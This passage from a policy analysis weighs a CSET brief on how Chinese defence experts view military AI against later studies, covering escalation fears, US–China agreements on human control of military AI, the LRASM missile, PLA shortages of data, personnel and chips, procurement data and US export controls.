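The central fears in Fedasiuk's brief also appear in all four later works, so he did not simply find a few unusual articles. But these works are not four independent confirmations. Bresnick worked at the same centre as Fedasiuk and used search terms that favoured articles about stability. Yuan wrote one of the other studies and co-wrote another. The Jamestown study and Yuan's 2026 brief both draw on an April 2025 article by Zhang Gaosheng, a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies, and both cite the 20 July 2021 issue of *PLA Daily*.

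Su and Yuan describe Chinese authors as clearly aware of Western debates, and two PLA analysts in their collection follow a 2019 article by the Western scholar James Johnson. An argument that appears in Chinese journals may therefore have begun in an English one. Its Chinese proponents can still believe it, but its frequency is weaker evidence of what the PLA has learned from its own forces. The United States is also central to shaping Chinese perceptions of military AI, according to *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025).

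These fears conflict with official Chinese thinking about crises. Bresnick explains that in PLA theory, China can control escalation and benefit from it, and that under official guidance from 2013, measured escalation is useful for political ends. He found no sign that the government would soon change its approach.

Chinese strategists have also been confident that a war with the United States would stay conventional. In *Dangerous Confidence?*, Cunningham and Fravel (2019) traced this to a belief that leaders would avoid even limited use of nuclear weapons. They warned that such confidence could make China slower to notice the risk of nuclear escalation. The AI literature challenges that belief, because leaders' restraint offers little protection if a war starts through a false warning or a system that fires without orders.

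### Arms racing and talks since 2020

Fedasiuk recommended that the United States avoid an arms race by weighing the drawbacks of systems such as the launcher tracker before building them. He argued that Chinese experts often cited the American lead as a reason to speed up their own research, but conceded that it was unclear whether China would hold back in return. The launcher example supports his argument, since a force that expects heavier losses can grow to compensate. Chinese analysts in the Jamestown study likewise expect American advances to lead China to make its nuclear forces more mobile and better able to get through defences.

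Neither government has visibly followed this advice. In February 2026 both declined to join an international declaration on military AI, and Yuan describes them as racing for superiority across a broad range of systems. China has called for agreements to prohibit the use of AI-enabled weapons against another country's strategic assets. Such a ban would cover an attack on mobile launchers, but it would be hard to verify because the software that tracks a launcher can also track an ordinary lorry. It would also leave both sides free to develop the weapons, which fits Su and Yuan's judgement that China was unlikely to propose limits on development.

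Fedasiuk's recommendation on escalation has fared better. He wanted confidence-building measures and "assertive negotiations", and he wanted talks on banning certain autonomous weapons or AI capabilities to remain separate from efforts to limit China's nuclear arsenal. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement still allows AI to process warnings and suggest a response, as long as a person gives the order.

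When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

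Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, he also said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This narrower version would allow a drone to fire without approval in a minor clash, where several Chinese authors expect escalation to begin. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

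A rule requiring human involvement addresses the fear of machines starting a war by themselves, but not the fear of losing the ability to retaliate. A system that finds all 100 launchers and waits for an officer to approve the strike would fully comply with the rule. It would be hard to follow Fedasiuk's advice to keep limits on such systems separate from nuclear arms control, because the danger these systems pose depends on how many launchers China has.

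Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, also announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks that week, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). But three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

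The incident channel could help if a drone fires by mistake and its owner wants to say so quickly. The channel works only if someone answers, and Bresnick notes that Chinese officials have often declined to use such channels in a crisis. They cut off several after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and they did not take the US defence secretary's calls when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023.

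## Who was thought to be ahead, and what held the PLA back

Fedasiuk found that Chinese authors believed the United States had more AI than public reporting indicated. This belief partly explains how much they feared American AI. According to CSET's summary of the brief, some relied on outdated or inaccurate projections of American spending and of the forces that would use "intelligentized weapons". Fedasiuk compared their discussions to the "missile gap" of the Cold War.

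After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, many Americans believed it was also building long-range nuclear missiles faster than the United States. Intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets would have hundreds within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed only a small number of Soviet launchers, and the United States was actually ahead.

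The comparison fits how the error arose, since both groups treated a rival's possible future forces as if they were nearly in service. But the Americans were wrong about who was ahead, whereas the Chinese authors were probably right about that in 2020 and exaggerated the distance. Their mistake is also harder to correct, because satellite photographs can't show how well a target recognition program works. Public reporting also omits secret American programmes, so some of what looks like exaggeration may have been a good guess.

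### The AGM-158C as a test case

The experts feared for Chinese air defences because of an American weapon, the AGM-158C Long Range Anti-Ship Missile. Bombers and carrier-based fighters can launch it from several hundred kilometres away. It flies a little below the speed of sound, reflects little radar energy, and drops close to the water for its final approach. It carries a sensor that detects ships' radar signals and an infrared camera that helps it recognise its target. Its designers wanted it to keep working when an enemy jams satellite navigation or cuts its data link.

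The brief calls the missile "AI-enabled", which is accurate only under a broad definition of AI. People choose the target before launch. The missile can then steer around defences it detects and distinguish the target from nearby ships, but engineers can program both functions without machine learning, for instance by comparing signals with a stored library. Public descriptions don't make clear how much machine learning the missile uses. Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), in *Harnessed Lightning*, point out that the Pentagon's definition of AI includes decades-old autopilots.

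Much of the danger to a ship comes from the curvature of the Earth. If a ship's radar stands 25 metres above the water and the missile flies at 5 metres, the radar cannot see it until the distance is about

4.12 × (√25 + √5) ≈ 30 kilometres.

At 280 metres a second, the missile covers that distance in about 107 seconds. If ten arrive together and the crew deals with them one at a time, it has less than 11 seconds for each. A radar aircraft overhead would give the crew more warning, though the missile's stealthy shape would reduce it. A missile without AI would leave the crew about as little time at the same height and speed. Better software mainly helps the missile find a ship whose position the attacker knows only roughly.

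Chinese authors may well have overrated the AI in the LRASM, but they had good reason to fear the missile, and Chinese researchers are still studying it. SOFX's *Chinese Researchers Simulate US Missile Attack Using LRASM Parameters* (2025) reports that, as part of an effort to develop countermeasures, they simulated American forces firing ten of the missiles at a large destroyer escorting a Chinese aircraft carrier near the Pratas Islands in the South China Sea.

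### Two countries that each think the other is winning

Prominent Americans were saying that China had won the AI race, or soon would. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a Lancaster University study, lists several, including American executives at Davos in 2019 and the Pentagon's former software chief in 2021. Many in Washington also believed that China cared less about the risks of AI. Bresnick told Lawfare that he asked people in government and industry why they thought so, was never quite satisfied with the answers, and decided to read what Chinese defence experts had written.

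Most of the authors Bresnick analysed thought the United States was ahead, and several pointed to publicly reported American tests. Researchers at Tsinghua, one of China's best universities, wrote that Chinese military AI was "still in its infancy" compared with that of other military powers, which Bresnick thinks may be an overstatement. Writers in the same literature also saw AI as a rare chance to overtake the United States.

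The Lancaster study covers 140 Chinese articles from 1988 to 2022 with both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Ninety of them mention the United States, which is named more often than all other countries combined. The tone is often admiring, and the stated aim is usually to catch up. Some authors also placed China behind Israel and Russia in putting military AI to practical use.

Interest in AI rose sharply in 2015 and 2016, after the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy for keeping its lead through new technology, and after AlphaGo's victory. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University argued that a force behind in mechanization could catch up by replacing equipment, but a force behind in intelligentization might never recover, because war might come first. Li Hao and Du Yanbo were among the few authors who urged patience, warning that building military theory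 on a vague understanding of AI could harm modernization.

Some of these writers had a stake in saying that China was behind. The study opens with a passage by Wang Li of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned company, who wrote that China "urgently needs to catch up" in military AI. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) lists the company among the three state-owned firms that won the most AI-related PLA contracts in 2023 and 2024. Both collections of articles also end in 2022, so they show little of what Chinese authors have thought since China's own language models became competitive.

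### Scarce data, people and chips

The experts in Fedasiuk's survey said that the PLA had limited access to data, that its people lacked technical literacy and security clearances, and that it was short of the advanced chips needed to develop and run large neural networks.

The first two obstacles make each other worse. A civilian engineer who knows how to train a model may lack the clearance to see the radar recordings it needs, and the officer who holds the recordings may not know which are useful. Chinese engineers also worried that their advances could spread abroad and took steps to stop technology from reaching the United States. Such precautions probably make it harder to share data inside China too.

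The Chinese writers Bresnick studied confirm the data problem in detail. Experts from the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that some military data exists only on paper, so other units cannot use it to train their systems. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, and exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat. Even a war would not supply clean data, because confusion and enemy deception make it hard to label what the sensors recorded. The writers' proposed remedies include simulated data, algorithms that learn from few examples, and help from commercial firms.

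Chinese writers also complained about sensors. The vice chairman of a Chinese sensor industry alliance wrote that China makes many kinds, but that they are much worse than the best foreign ones. Poor sensors produce poor data, no matter how much of it an armed force collects. Others complained about a lack of standards, without which a drone from one manufacturer may be unable to exchange data with a ship from another. Testing is also difficult because nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face, and the PLA lacked agreed standards for the tests it could run.

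Many of the authors distrusted the technology and feared that systems nobody could explain or predict might hit civilians or friendly troops. These worries contradict the belief that Chinese experts care little about AI's risks, but they are not evidence that China is behind. Bresnick notes that the American military seems to face similar difficulties with trust, data and secure networks, and a problem that slows both sides doesn't necessarily change which one is ahead.

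His study can neither confirm nor refute the brief's claims about the workforce and chips. The articles he read raised workforce problems, but he left these out of his analysis. Only a few articles stressed the need for Chinese-made chips, and nearly all the articles appeared before the United States imposed broad controls on chip exports in October 2022.

### What the PLA has been buying

Fedasiuk and colleagues found 343 AI-related contracts among 18,354 public equipment contracts from April to November 2020, or 1.9%. The average was worth about $240,000. To estimate annual spending, they applied the same share to the PLA's equipment budget:

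0.019 × $86 billion ≈ $1.6 billion.

They treated this as a minimum, took $2.7 billion from earlier CSET work as a maximum, and concluded that China was probably spending about as much as the United States. The estimate is rough because it assumes that AI's share of the money equals its share of the contracts, and the contracts with published prices total only about $49 million. Equal spending also would not prove equal ability. Even so, both the estimate and a simulated dogfight that Fedasiuk (2021) described in an opinion article cast some doubt on the idea that the United States was far ahead. In the dogfight, an AI system reportedly beat a leading PLA pilot, only months after the American military had reached the same milestone.

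Purchase contracts supported the brief's point that the PLA depended on foreign chips. PLA units and defence companies were buying systems that used processors from the American firms Nvidia and Xilinx, sometimes through intermediaries. Researchers at a Chinese ministry estimated that the country imported more than 90% of its high-end chips.

Purchases have grown since. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. The number rose from 1,039 in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20% (their report mistakenly says 16%). Comparing these figures with the 343 contracts from eight months of 2020 is less reliable, because McFaul and colleagues searched different records with the help of language models. Contracts remained small, averaging about $256,000 where the notice gave a price.

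The notices list 1,560 winners. Of the 338 that won at least twice, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, most of them founded after 2010. Sichuan Tengden, founded in 2016, sold the PLA Rocket Force a complete combat drone, a kind of order that used to go only to state-owned firms. Hiring such companies gives the PLA access to engineers it does not employ, which eases one part of its shortage of people, but it does not train officers to judge when to doubt the software.

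CSET's February 2026 study of more than 9,000 PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 suggests that concerns about PLA personnel persist. The PLA wants decision support systems partly to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officers. This is risky because weak officers are also the least likely to notice bad advice. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Bresnick questions whether the PLA has the technical workforce it needs and adds that centralized decision-making may keep it from benefiting much from such systems.

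The requests also show how the PLA is trying to overcome its shortage of data. It sought software to combine readings from satellites, drones and sonar, and to map underwater noise, temperature and salinity, all of which help in finding American submarines. An armed force can gather such data daily in peacetime. CSET could not tell which of the requests led to working systems.

### Chips after the export controls

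In September 2022 the US Commerce Department banned exports to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the leading chips for training AI. Three years later, Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records. It found that the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and seven universities with a history of defence research had filed 35 patent applications citing the A100 and 15 citing Huawei's Ascend chips, the Chinese substitute. A PLA Rocket Force university was still describing work with A100s in a patent filed in June 2025.

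Reuters could not tell whether the chips had arrived before the ban. A Nvidia spokesman said that small quantities of old chips enable nothing new, and that China has more than enough domestic chips for all its military applications. Nvidia has an interest in saying this because it wants to sell to China, but Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao of the National University of Defense Technology also told Reuters in 2024 that the restrictions affected research only "to some degree". Sunny Cheung, a Jamestown analyst, found that the PLA was increasingly using contractors who claim to use only Chinese hardware, which Reuters could not confirm.

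The effect of a chip shortage depends on the task. A laboratory needs only a handful of processors to train software that recognises ships in photographs, but it needs thousands to train a large language model. The PLA can avoid training its own language model by using one that a Chinese company has already trained. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders in 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek's models. CSET objects that the PLA is benefiting from Chinese models trained on American chips.

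By late 2026 all three obstacles remained but had narrowed. Combat data is still scarce, but other military data is probably easier to get than in 2020. The PLA can hire better engineers, but there is little sign that it has solved the problem of technical skill in its own ranks, and little direct evidence on clearances. Chips now mainly constrain the largest models and the companies that train them. This judgement about chips is the most likely to become outdated, because it rests on tenders and patents from 2025 and earlier, and both American export controls and Chinese chipmaking are changing quickly.

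### Whether restricting access would work

Fedasiuk recommended that the United States preserve its lead by restricting the PLA's access to data, personnel and advanced chips. Washington has far more control over access to some of these than to others.

The United States has the least scope to restrict data. It cannot withhold combat experience, which China lacks anyway, and much of what the PLA asks for, such as news reports and ships' broadcast positions, is public. American universities can end partnerships with Chinese ones, as Berkeley did with Tsinghua and Michigan did with Shanghai Jiao Tong University after a congressional report in 2024. This may slow the training of some Chinese researchers, but it does not affect the technical literacy of PLA officers. McFaul and colleagues warn that blanket restrictions could also damage American science. In CSET's *China Is Using the Private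 Sector to Advance Military AI*, Bresnick says the "sledgehammer approach" has momentum "because it's easy".

Chips offer the most leverage because so few companies make the best ones. Restrictions on named buyers have worked poorly. Only 22 of the 273 suppliers in *Harnessed Lightning* were on an American control or sanctions list, and most of the newer private vendors are not sanctioned either. A ban on all sales to China avoids having to identify each military supplier, but it still has to stop smuggling and resale, and a small laboratory needs only a few chips.

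The advice also conflicts with Fedasiuk's own case against arms racing. That case rests partly on Chinese experts citing the gap as a reason to speed up, and a policy designed to preserve the gap would leave them that reason. The conflict may be less serious than it looks, because the Lancaster study dates the sense of urgency to 2015 and 2016, years before the chip controls could have prompted it.

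The export controls probably matter more for where China directs its effort. Chinese buyers had little reason to choose worse domestic chips while Nvidia's were freely available. Fedasiuk and colleagues warned in 2021 that cutting off the PLA could strengthen China's own chip industry. Contractors now advertise Huawei hardware, an early sign that this is happening, although Beijing was also pressing companies to buy Chinese. If domestic chips become good enough, the United States will lose its strongest source of leverage. The controls therefore give the United States time, and they are most useful if Chinese chipmakers are slow to catch up.

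Washington could also try to correct the exaggerated beliefs, for example by publishing more about what weapons such as the AGM-158C cannot do. This would weaken the case for a Chinese build-up without giving China any chips. But the US Navy benefits if an enemy fears its missiles, and Chinese planners might not believe the information. Correcting a mistake also doesn't always stop the spending it started. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles after satellite photographs had disproved the missile gap.
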